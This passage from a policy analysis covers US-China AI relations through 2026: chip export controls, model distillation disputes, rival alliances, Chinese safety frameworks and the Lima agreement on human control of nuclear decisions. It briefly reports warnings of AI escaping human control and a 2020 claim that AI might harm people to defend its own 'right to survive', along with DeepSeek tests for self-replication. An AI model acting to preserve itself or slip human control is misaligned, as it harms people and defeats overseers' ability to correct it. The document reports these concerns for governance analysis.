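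### What officials feared in 2026

Chinese officials' more immediate worry in 2026 was that someone would use a foreign model against them. Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI affairs at the Foreign Ministry, told an August meeting in Xi'an that some AI models reportedly could attack critical infrastructure (Sun, 2026, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*). A senior UN official was in the audience. Sun repeated Xi's demand for human control but described countries' duties only in general terms, saying that they should face the risks squarely and work together against abuse. He also complained that a few countries or companies might monopolize AI resources.

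Sun compared development and security to the two wings of a bird, and said there would be no development without security. On this view, safety measures protect growth. This argument could persuade a Chinese planner to accept testing, but it gives little reason to accept a limit on capabilities that Chinese industry might want.

Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, called for stronger AI security, and Chinese authorities regarded closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to national security, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) noted that Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them for defense. TC260 had already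 warned that criminals could adapt such models too.

American officials also feared Mythos, but they could restrict it because an American company made it, while Chinese officials had to worry about who was using it. For Beijing, a powerful hacking model fits the view that the United States is trying to contain China as easily as it fits warnings about catastrophic risk.

### What Chinese laboratories and companies test

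The most detailed Chinese rules for frontier risk come from researchers. Zhang and colleagues describe the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published in July 2025. Under the framework, a developer that reaches a "yellow line" should add protection and oversight before going further. A "red line" marks unacceptable risk, and crossing one can lead to restrictions on releasing the model or developing it further. The framework is unusual in Chinese writing on AI risk because a dangerous result could stop the work.

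The thresholds cover hacking, biological threats and loss of control. A model crosses one of the red lines in biology if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. To check for this, the laboratory's framework prescribes WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research. Such tests measure a model's knowledge more easily than what a novice could do with its help, so a safe result is only partly reassuring. Under the framework, developers should also predict a model's abilities before building it, by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models, and keep monitoring it after release.

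In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them, including with "red teaming," in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. An update in July 2025 added a promise to strengthen assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields," and five more companies signed.

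DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the tests were or whether the company would have delayed a release because of them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated research institute, did report some findings on hacking. In November 2025 it evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without training could get complete attack code from them.

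The same institute conceded in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2026) that defenses against AI risks were still exploratory and that testing was becoming harder. Government testing has concentrated on more familiar problems. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities were building a benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

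### What the comparative studies found

Two studies compare what people in both countries write about AI risk. Wasil and Durgin looked for public statements about extreme risks by officials, leading scientists and company experts. For China, they started with the common Chinese term for AGI and used it to find related terms to search for, such as "existential risk." They found experts in both countries who worried about AGI, AI escaping control, and an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly improves itself. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that such an explosion would by default be catastrophic.

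Another example is Fang Binxing, whom many Chinese people call the father of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. In 2020 he warned that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive."

Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, so they could not measure how common such views are. They call the Chinese scholars who discuss threats to human existence an influential minority, and they acknowledge that their method was subjective. The study shows that some influential people in China talk about extreme risk, but it can't show that Chinese experts worry as much as American ones.

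Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic comparison, analyzing more than 40 policy and corporate governance documents from the two countries in their original languages. They used categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI rules, and found strong or moderate agreement on several subjects, including the need for reliable and transparent systems. But the Chinese documents tended to treat dangerous capabilities as a problem of harmful content, which puts instructions for making a weapon in the same category as other forbidden output. A Chinese regulator might respond by filtering the model's answers, while an American safety researcher would also want to know what the model could do without the filter.

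Chinese specialists in international security use terms closer to the American ones. In the June 2026 collection from Tsinghua CISS, Sun Chenghao lists loss of control over advanced AI as a technical risk that both countries share, alongside hallucinations and models that people cannot interpret. His colleague Xiao Qian names biological misuse and AI-assisted cyberattacks, but warns that "excessive securitisation" of technology deepens mistrust. Both work in a field whose members regularly meet American experts, and they wrote in English, so they may not be typical.

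### How much force the language has

There is mixed evidence for the skeptical view that Chinese officials talk about loss of control to impress foreigners. In its favor, TC260 issued the first two frameworks in English as well as Chinese, and Lu thinks Beijing needs to address international concerns if it wants to lead on AI. But the Foreign Ministry has given the phrase surprisingly little emphasis. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), its English summary of the July speech, keeps "human control" but omits the sentence on loss of control, which Sun Xiaobo also left out.

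TC260 also launches its frameworks at China's annual cybersecurity week. Sheehan and Singer point out that in 2025 Beijing could have waited a week and presented the second version at the United Nations, but it promoted AI adoption there instead. They conclude that the document was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers.

Chinese scholars also write about catastrophe for each other. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, published *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) in a Chinese policy journal. He uses the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a metaphor for an AI disaster and recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and backup systems that tolerate errors. Foreign contact can also bring these subjects into Chinese debate. In March 2026, Tsinghua CISS published a Chinese-language report on how terrorists and criminals might misuse frontier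 AI. The report grew out of talks with Brookings and a European mediation group the month before.

The doubt about practical effect is more justified. Geopolitechs writes that the academic debate seems to have limited influence on policy, and Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing puts more weight on development than on risk in both words and actions. But they expect China to turn guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. TC260 drafted a list of standards within four months of the first framework, and it began recruiting organizations to write a standard for grading risks ten days after the second. However, the early standards that took effect included rules for labeling AI-generated content, which suited Beijing's existing interest in controlling information.

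Concern about catastrophe has not made Beijing receptive to American calls for restraint. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reported that Beijing released the third framework in September 2026 while showing no interest in a pause on American terms. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told the newspaper that AI was a "core sovereignty capability" for China. A government that thinks this way may accept strict tests of its own models and still refuse to let foreigners decide how capable they become.

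China may adopt stricter rules. In November 2026 officials were preparing safety standards covering development through deployment, along with legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, but had not announced a timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). If the standards require tests for loss of control during development, they could cover the internal research models that the current release reviews probably miss.

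## Chips, copied models and rival alliances

In 2026 the United States and China argued over chips, over Chinese models that Washington alleged were copied from American ones, and over which alliance other countries should join. The United States gives up sales when it restricts chip exports, and China gives up computing power when it declines to buy American chips. American officials mostly said they were protecting a lead in an important technology, while Chinese officials mostly said Washington was denying other countries the means to develop.

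### What the chip controls are for

The US government's official reasons for its chip export controls have changed. The Commerce Department introduced the controls on October 7, 2022, saying that China was using advanced chips in military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and in human rights abuses. The rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

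In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which placed a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* described the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted safety and security conditions. This was the closest the controls came to the catastrophic-risk framing, because the rule treated the model itself as dangerous in the wrong hands. The government never enforced the rule, and the Trump administration formally scrapped it in November 2026.

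A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell chips to China. The bureau justified the change by citing the need to maintain America's "technological superiority" and the national security benefits of leading in AI.

### Licensed sales of the H200

The January 2026 rule covers Nvidia's H200, comparable chips from other makers, and weaker ones. The bureau used to presume it would refuse licenses to sell these chips to China, but under the rule it decides case by case. A seller has to show that its exports will not delay American customers' orders. It can ship no more than half as much of a product to China as it ships within the United States, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips before export. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who rents computing time on them.

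Most of these conditions concern supply and who gets the chips. None of the conditions in the bureau's summary requires buyers to check whether the models they train are dangerous. The rule also kept a presumption that exports to Chinese companies' operations abroad would be refused, so a Chinese firm could find it easier to get H200s for a data center in China than for one in Malaysia.

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia chips. Each could buy up to 75,000, for a total of about 750,000. Later that month, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) said Nvidia had not delivered any. In November Bessent still saw a "paucity of orders," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military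 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Each side blames the other for the missing sales. Trump said China had not approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan researchers argue that this reverses cause and effect. They write that sending the chips through the United States for testing raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and that Washington also demanded a share of the revenue. They see accepting these terms as recognizing American authority over the supply chain. Both explanations are probably partly right, since Beijing had restricted H200 imports to protect Chinese chipmakers.

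This makes the effect of the controls hard to measure. Fudan University cites figures showing that China's share of Nvidia's revenue has fallen from more than 20 percent to about 5 percent, and that Chinese-made chips accounted for more than 41 percent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025. These figures are good evidence that Chinese suppliers are replacing American ones. They don't show whether Chinese labs have as much computing power as they would have had without the controls, though the labs almost certainly have less.

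### Rented computing power

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent time on one in another country. The Commerce Department issued a rule to address this on November 16, 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, where he was to meet Xi. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing limits. The title uses Trump's new term for AI, but the rule's purpose would have been familiar in 2023.

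Under the rule, suppliers need a license for any data center anywhere that exceeds a set amount of computing power and serves companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "aggregate TPP," a measure of processing performance. By Nvidia's specifications, about 760 H200s would reach it, so the rule affects facilities that are fairly small by frontier AI standards. Data centers that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain a license. Stan reported that the rule would take effect on publication in the Federal Register, while the Associated Press reported that it applied immediately.

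Exporters also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials see a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt too. Washington therefore left room for some ordinary Chinese commerce, which suggests it does not want to block every Chinese use of AI. There is no good evidence yet of how much computing power the rule has taken away.

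### Chips as something to trade

American officials, like Chinese ones, treat chips as a trade issue. They call chips a matter of national security but also bargain over them, though the two governments kept chips out of their official AI talks.

The November rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood "both sides of it," according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). His relaxed response to the delay suggests he doesn't think a few thousand more chips might decide who controls the future.

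In May he had told reporters that the H200 "didn't come up" in Beijing, then said that it had and that "something could happen on that." Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded less flexible soon afterward, saying it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy and overtake it. The administration has neither cut China off nor opened the market, and Fudan University reasonably calls this a compromise between keeping a customer and holding back a competitor.

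### The case for the containment reading

Chinese commentators who see the controls as containment can quote the Commerce Department's January rule, in which officials wrote that they wanted to ensure the buying country's advanced computing would not "exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States." If weapons were the only concern, keeping chips from military buyers would be enough, but a rule that compares the computing power of whole countries also limits hospitals, carmakers and universities.

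The United States has also widened the controls whenever Chinese firms found a legal way around them. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that the controls apply to Chinese companies wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The controls now cover rented machines too. Many of the Americans who warn about AI want even tighter controls. When the same person asks for both stricter chip limits and a slowdown, people in Beijing have an obvious reason to suspect that both proposals have the same purpose.

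The *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, argued in July 2026 that Washington no longer expected to defeat China outright and was trying to make its advantage last as long as possible, according to Asia Times. The Chinese columnist Chen Xia predicted that the AI talks would produce only "toothless" clauses on risk, because Washington would not compromise on the technology China wants.

American officials openly say they want to stay ahead of China, so the containment reading is right on that point. The claim that safety is only a pretext is less convincing. Fear of weak safeguards led to the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's latest models, including citizens of allied countries. Anthropic, an American company, lost customers and American partners were annoyed, yet the order had little to do with China in particular. The offer of hundreds of thousands of H200s doesn't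 fit a policy of pure containment either, although a Chinese skeptic could reply that Washington wants China to stay dependent on American chips.

### The reply that a lead is a form of safety

Bessent said in November that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. In May he had argued that the United States could discuss AI with China only because "we are in the lead," and that China wanted to talk about guardrails for the same reason. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also warned in September that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026).

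The argument is strongest for cyberattacks. If American companies get a powerful hacking model months before anyone else, they can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. A lead could also give them time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner argued.

The argument works less well for loss of control, because an American system that nobody can stop would be dangerous however far behind China was. It could also justify seeking an ever larger lead, since neither Bessent nor the export rules specify how large a lead would be enough. Nor do they require American labs to use any of that lead to proceed more cautiously. Without such a commitment, Beijing cannot easily tell a safety policy from an ordinary wish to win. The controls may also weaken the bargaining position that Bessent values, because if they lead China to make its own chips, it will have less to gain from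 a deal.

### Copied models

In April 2026 the White House science office issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on what it called "adversarial distillation." To distill a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In the memorandum, officials accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American frontier systems without permission. They asked government agencies and AI companies to share intelligence and coordinate their defenses.

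The next day, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said there was no evidence for the accusation, according to *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026). He asked Washington to respect the facts and do more to help scientific exchange. The state newspaper's own account called the charge a "smear" and urged an end to "technological coercion." Beijing was treating the US accusation of theft as an excuse for more restrictions.

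Asia Times reports that Chinese firms such as DeepSeek turned to distillation as Washington tightened its chip controls, because learning from another company's model takes fewer expensive chips. If that is right, the controls helped create the problem that NSTM-4 describes. Distillation also makes the controls less effective than they seem, because a company in China can learn from a model running on chips it isn't allowed to buy.

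It is unclear how much Chinese models owe to copying. In July Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese firms had built models on American ones. Fudan University credits Chinese engineering, and cites Stanford's finding that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Either copying or good engineering could produce a gap that small, and Chinese labs may well have done both. Samples of the suspicious traffic, or tests showing that a Chinese model repeats an American model's peculiar mistakes, would be better evidence than any ranking.

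The public argument about distillation has mostly been about intellectual property, but there is also a safety case against it, because a copy can pick up a model's abilities without the safeguards its developer added. Copying matters even more for a slowdown. If the leading labs paused but kept selling access to their models, others could keep catching up by training on their outputs, so an agreement would have to cover access to existing models as well as the building of new ones.

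### Two groups of countries

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the founding declaration, in which the signers promised to reduce "coercive dependencies" and to protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern." The signers did not name China, but they also objected to state-backed overcapacity and dumping, which are standard American complaints about Chinese industry.

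China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it in November.

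| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonbinding declaration | Treaty creating an intergovernmental body |
| Members at launch | 7 | 29 |
| Later count | 25 (August 2026) | 38 (November 2026) |
| Some members | Japan, India, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates | Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan |
| Stated aim | Reliable supply chains among trusted partners | AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" |
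| What members might get | Investment, industrial sites, faster shipping | Training and practical help, mainly for developing countries |

The later membership figures for Pax Silica come from ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and those for the Chinese-led body come from Xinhua. The Chinese-led body has more members, but that doesn't necessarily give it more influence, because Pax Silica includes Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which make equipment and components that the whole chip industry needs.

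American officials promote Pax Silica partly in the language of development. At its June 2026 summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement that favored pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, as saying governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity," not restriction. This is close to what a Chinese diplomat might say. When asked about danger, Helberg mentioned cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

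By August the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signers that those who joined China's competing framework would probably be left out of the American-led coalition. ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides in AI race* (2026) quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that countries had the right to choose their partners and called for respect for their "digital sovereignty," according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). Helberg has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive."

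The two governments disagree about a cargo platform that Washington is testing in Panama to verify where AI equipment and minerals come from and who has handled them. Helberg presents the platform as a way to speed up shipping for trusted partners. Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026) cites media comments that it serves a technology blockade of China.

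Many countries have avoided choosing between the American and Chinese groups. Kazakhstan had joined both by July, so it would be an early test of whether Washington means what it wrote. Simanjuntak (2026), in *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica*, reports that Singapore and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian countries to have signed the American declaration. Other countries in the region preferred separate trade deals with Washington. Indonesia signed one in February and then joined the Chinese-led organization in July.

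Washington has also given its partners reasons to hesitate. After the June order on Anthropic's models, which the government later reversed, India asked for assurances that this would not happen again, and European leaders argued for relying less on American AI. In November the Commerce Department put Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, on the list of countries that need licenses for advanced chips, so the diplomatic label "trusted partner" evidently does not guarantee access to hardware.

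In November the United States and nine other members of the American group signed a declaration on sensitive technologies and supply chain security. The title of Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) is a fair summary of the official Chinese reaction. Neither group has acted to limit AI's capabilities, and their visible results so far are mostly signatures, projects and training.

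### Why Chinese firms give models away

Chinese companies turned to open-weight models partly because they were short of chips and money. A company that sells access to a closed model has to run it for every customer, which takes many chips. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own machines. This also makes foreign users more comfortable using the model if they don't want to send data to China.

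Chinese companies have a financial reason to give their models away, because a closed model has to win customers against richer American rivals. Fudan University cites Stanford figures showing that private investment in AI is about 23 times as large in the United States as in China. According to CSIS, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion in January 2026, less than Tesla alone. Giving a model away is cheap advertising, and developers who build on it may later pay for the company's cloud services.

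Shortages alone don't explain why Chinese firms published their models. Meta had plenty of chips and capital when it gave away its Llama models, and it did so partly because it hoped to shape what other developers used. Chinese firms may have had the same hope, and some might have published their models even without export controls.

Beijing has turned this business strategy into a diplomatic message. CGTN (2026) presented the new Shanghai organization as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. At its launch, Xi contrasted a "solo performance" by one country with a "symphony of global collaboration," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Free models make the message much more credible, because a programmer in Kenya, for example, can already download Alibaba's Qwen. They also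 serve Chinese interests, since low prices help Chinese firms enter developing economies and secure future revenue there, as CSIS notes.

Evidence of usage supports part of this account. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in its customer service. Chinese models' lead in Hugging Face downloads is weaker evidence, because software can download the same model repeatedly.

Another popular measure is the Chinese share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account. It is a useful sign of what developers pick when they can easily switch models and compare prices. But it counts how much text the models process, so a few programs running all day can outweigh thousands of people who ask an occasional question. OpenRouter also misses people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy from OpenAI or Anthropic without a middleman, which probably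 makes American models look less popular than they are. It undercounts Chinese models too, because it misses people who run downloaded models on their own computers. A high Chinese share would show that many developers like cheap, capable models, but not that poor countries are getting access to AI.

Free weights solve only part of the problem for those countries, because large models also need expensive hardware and reliable electricity. The November rule made American chips harder to buy in Indonesia and Brazil, both members of the Shanghai organization. China could offer its own chips, but its companies are still short of them at home.

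## The Geneva talks of 2024 and the agreement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They reached no agreement, issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office. In November, however, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### How the Geneva meeting came about

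The talks grew out of a November 2023 summit at Woodside, near San Francisco, where the two presidents agreed that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. American officials had wanted more. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* cites a New York Times report that the summit set up no formal discussions on barring AI from the command and control of nuclear weapons. Instead, Biden's aides said Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, would keep talking to Foreign Minister Wang Yi.

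Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the Geneva meeting, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reported that an American official said the talks would focus on risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and would not aim for particular deliverables. American officials also ruled out joint research and any negotiation over "technology protection policies," which include the chip export controls. Washington had therefore excluded what was probably Beijing's main request before the talks began.

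### Two delegations with different purposes

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Party's foreign affairs office.

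The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in unofficial discussions on AI governance, took the choice of Yang as a sign that Beijing was thinking mainly about its relations with Washington. The choice put the ministry's Americas department in charge, although the arms control department normally handles negotiations on global AI governance. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compared this approach to the climate talks and called AI a "cooperation pillar" in the wider relationship. The American team, led by senior technology and national security officials, treated the meeting as a specialized exchange about AI's dangers.

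The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says more bluntly that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts. This is probably too simple, since four of the six Chinese bodies at the talks dealt with technology or the economy, including the one that regulates chatbots. A government's choice of delegation leader is good evidence of what it wants from a meeting, but not of how much the delegation knows.

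Geopolitechs described the same difference among experts outside government. Americans kept asking whether China took "existential risks" seriously, a term Geopolitechs used mainly for AI's use in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Most Chinese experts were more concerned about their country's right to develop and how far American sanctions would go. Some also thought China was ahead on regulation, and doubted that Washington would regulate AI at all, because Congress had passed no law on it and Biden's executive order might not outlast the election. Trump revoked the order eight months after the Geneva meeting.

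Each government published its own account of the talks. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) says the United States raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC," which probably referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. China's Foreign Ministry reported taking a "stern stance" on American restrictions, according to a translation by Geopolitechs. It also said the United Nations should lead on global rules, while the White House wrote only of building "global consensus."

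The two governments differed more in their demands than in their vocabulary. The White House mentioned using AI for sustainable development in both rich and poor countries, and China's Foreign Ministry said that both sides had explained how they saw AI's risks. Officials on each side could use the other's terms without conceding anything the other wanted.

### Why no second round followed

Sullivan and Wang discussed AI again near Beijing in August 2024. According to the Chinese account, *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of talks "at an appropriate time." The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions AI safety and risk but not a second round.

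Explanations for why the round never took place are partly guesswork. The Americans had sought nothing specific in Geneva and had refused to bargain over chips, so neither side had much unfinished business. An American election was also ten weeks away. A week after the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, had warned that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the rest of the relationship. After Trump took office, Geopolitechs found his administration lukewarm about safety talks and more interested in chips and computing power. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, both sides promised to cooperate on AI, but they did not agree to new official talks until May 2026.

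Some former American officials think such talks are worthwhile even without results. Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, said the talks let Washington see where China is going with AI. She added that a country that cut itself off could not understand its rival's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This argument would hardly reassure a Chinese official who already suspects that safety talks are a form of containment.

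### From refusal to agreement on nuclear weapons

China rejected the nuclear rule at first. In June 2024 Chhabra said that Washington did not want autonomous systems "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that Beijing did not agree. Chinese officials had rejected such limits in Geneva, according to The Washington Times (2024). In September China also declined to sign a nonbinding declaration from a Seoul summit on military AI. The declaration called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, Fortune (2024) reported.

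Two months later, at a meeting in Lima, Xi accepted a narrower sentence. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), it affirms "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The sentence does not mention AI, though the rest of the paragraph does. Xinhua added the words "instead of AI" in a short English report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024).

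China published more than one account of the meeting. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces the main readout in English, and Han and Yang reported it in Chinese for Xinhua. The Foreign Ministry's spokesperson issued a longer version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The table shows which of three points each account includes.

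| Account | Human control of nuclear decisions | Need to address AI's risks | Caution with military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese spokesperson's overview | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main Chinese readout | Yes | No | No |
| Xinhua's short report | Yes | No | No |

The spokesperson's overview shows that China had accepted all three points. In shorter accounts, Chinese officials and journalists kept the nuclear rule but dropped the general statements about danger. They also kept a line about promoting "AI for good," which fits the development framing.

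### Why this rule was acceptable

Both governments gave up very little by agreeing to the rule. It was already American policy, and the Biden administration had written an explicit prohibition into a national security memorandum the month before, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell said in June 2024 that China was reluctant to discuss anything that might limit its growing nuclear arsenal, but he thought it might be willing to talk about AI. The statement agreed in Lima did not limit either country's warheads, which an estimate cited by RSIS put at about 500 for China and 3,708 for the United States.

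The two presidents could also agree on human control of nuclear weapons without agreeing about what AI is. An American who fears catastrophe and a Chinese planner who mainly wants AI in factories can both support it. Neither president is likely to have wanted a machine to decide whether to use these weapons. The rule does not restrict chips, companies or civilian research, and it doesn't depend on any forecast about AGI.

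Sullivan wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the agreement still took more than a year to negotiate. He thinks Chinese officials are inherently skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so Beijing would be breaking with Moscow by agreeing. When reporters in Lima asked what had changed, Sullivan referred them to the Chinese, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The approaching change of government in Washington may have helped, since Xi could offer Biden a success while conceding little, and show Trump that agreements were possible.

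### What the sentence leaves unverified

People often describe the Lima agreement as broader than it is. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls it an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems, but the published sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons. It leaves both countries free to use AI to detect incoming missiles, sort the warnings or recommend targets. A president with a few minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would formally be in control, but might have little real choice.

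The sentence doesn't define control either. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand, which could reportedly launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders were killed. A government with such a system could argue that a person made the decision in advance by switching it on. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He proposed that the two countries examine deployment and decision-making step by step for limits both could accept.

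Biden and Xi did not arrange inspections, exchanges of information or penalties. Verification would be difficult anyway. Sullivan points out that inspectors can count missiles and warheads much more easily than they can examine algorithms. American officials had also hoped to work with China to rank the dangers of military AI and compare methods of testing it, but neither idea appears in accounts of the Lima meeting. Sullivan said he saw no imminent danger that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, and that he had no assurance Trump would carry out the agreement. The agreement required both countries to keep doing what they said they were already doing, and outsiders cannot check whether they are.

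### The unofficial dialogues

American and Chinese experts began discussing AI long before their governments did. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS started a dialogue on AI and international security in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. The two institutions also produced three reports on terminology to address problems in translating words such as *anquan* and *shikong*. In May 2024, around the time of the Geneva talks, experts with close ties to both governments met in Thailand for what DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) called a deeper exchange.

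Former senior officials also met through another channel. In August 2024, former Chinese ambassador Cui Tiankai joined a video meeting co-chaired on the American side by former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers and former senior Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024).

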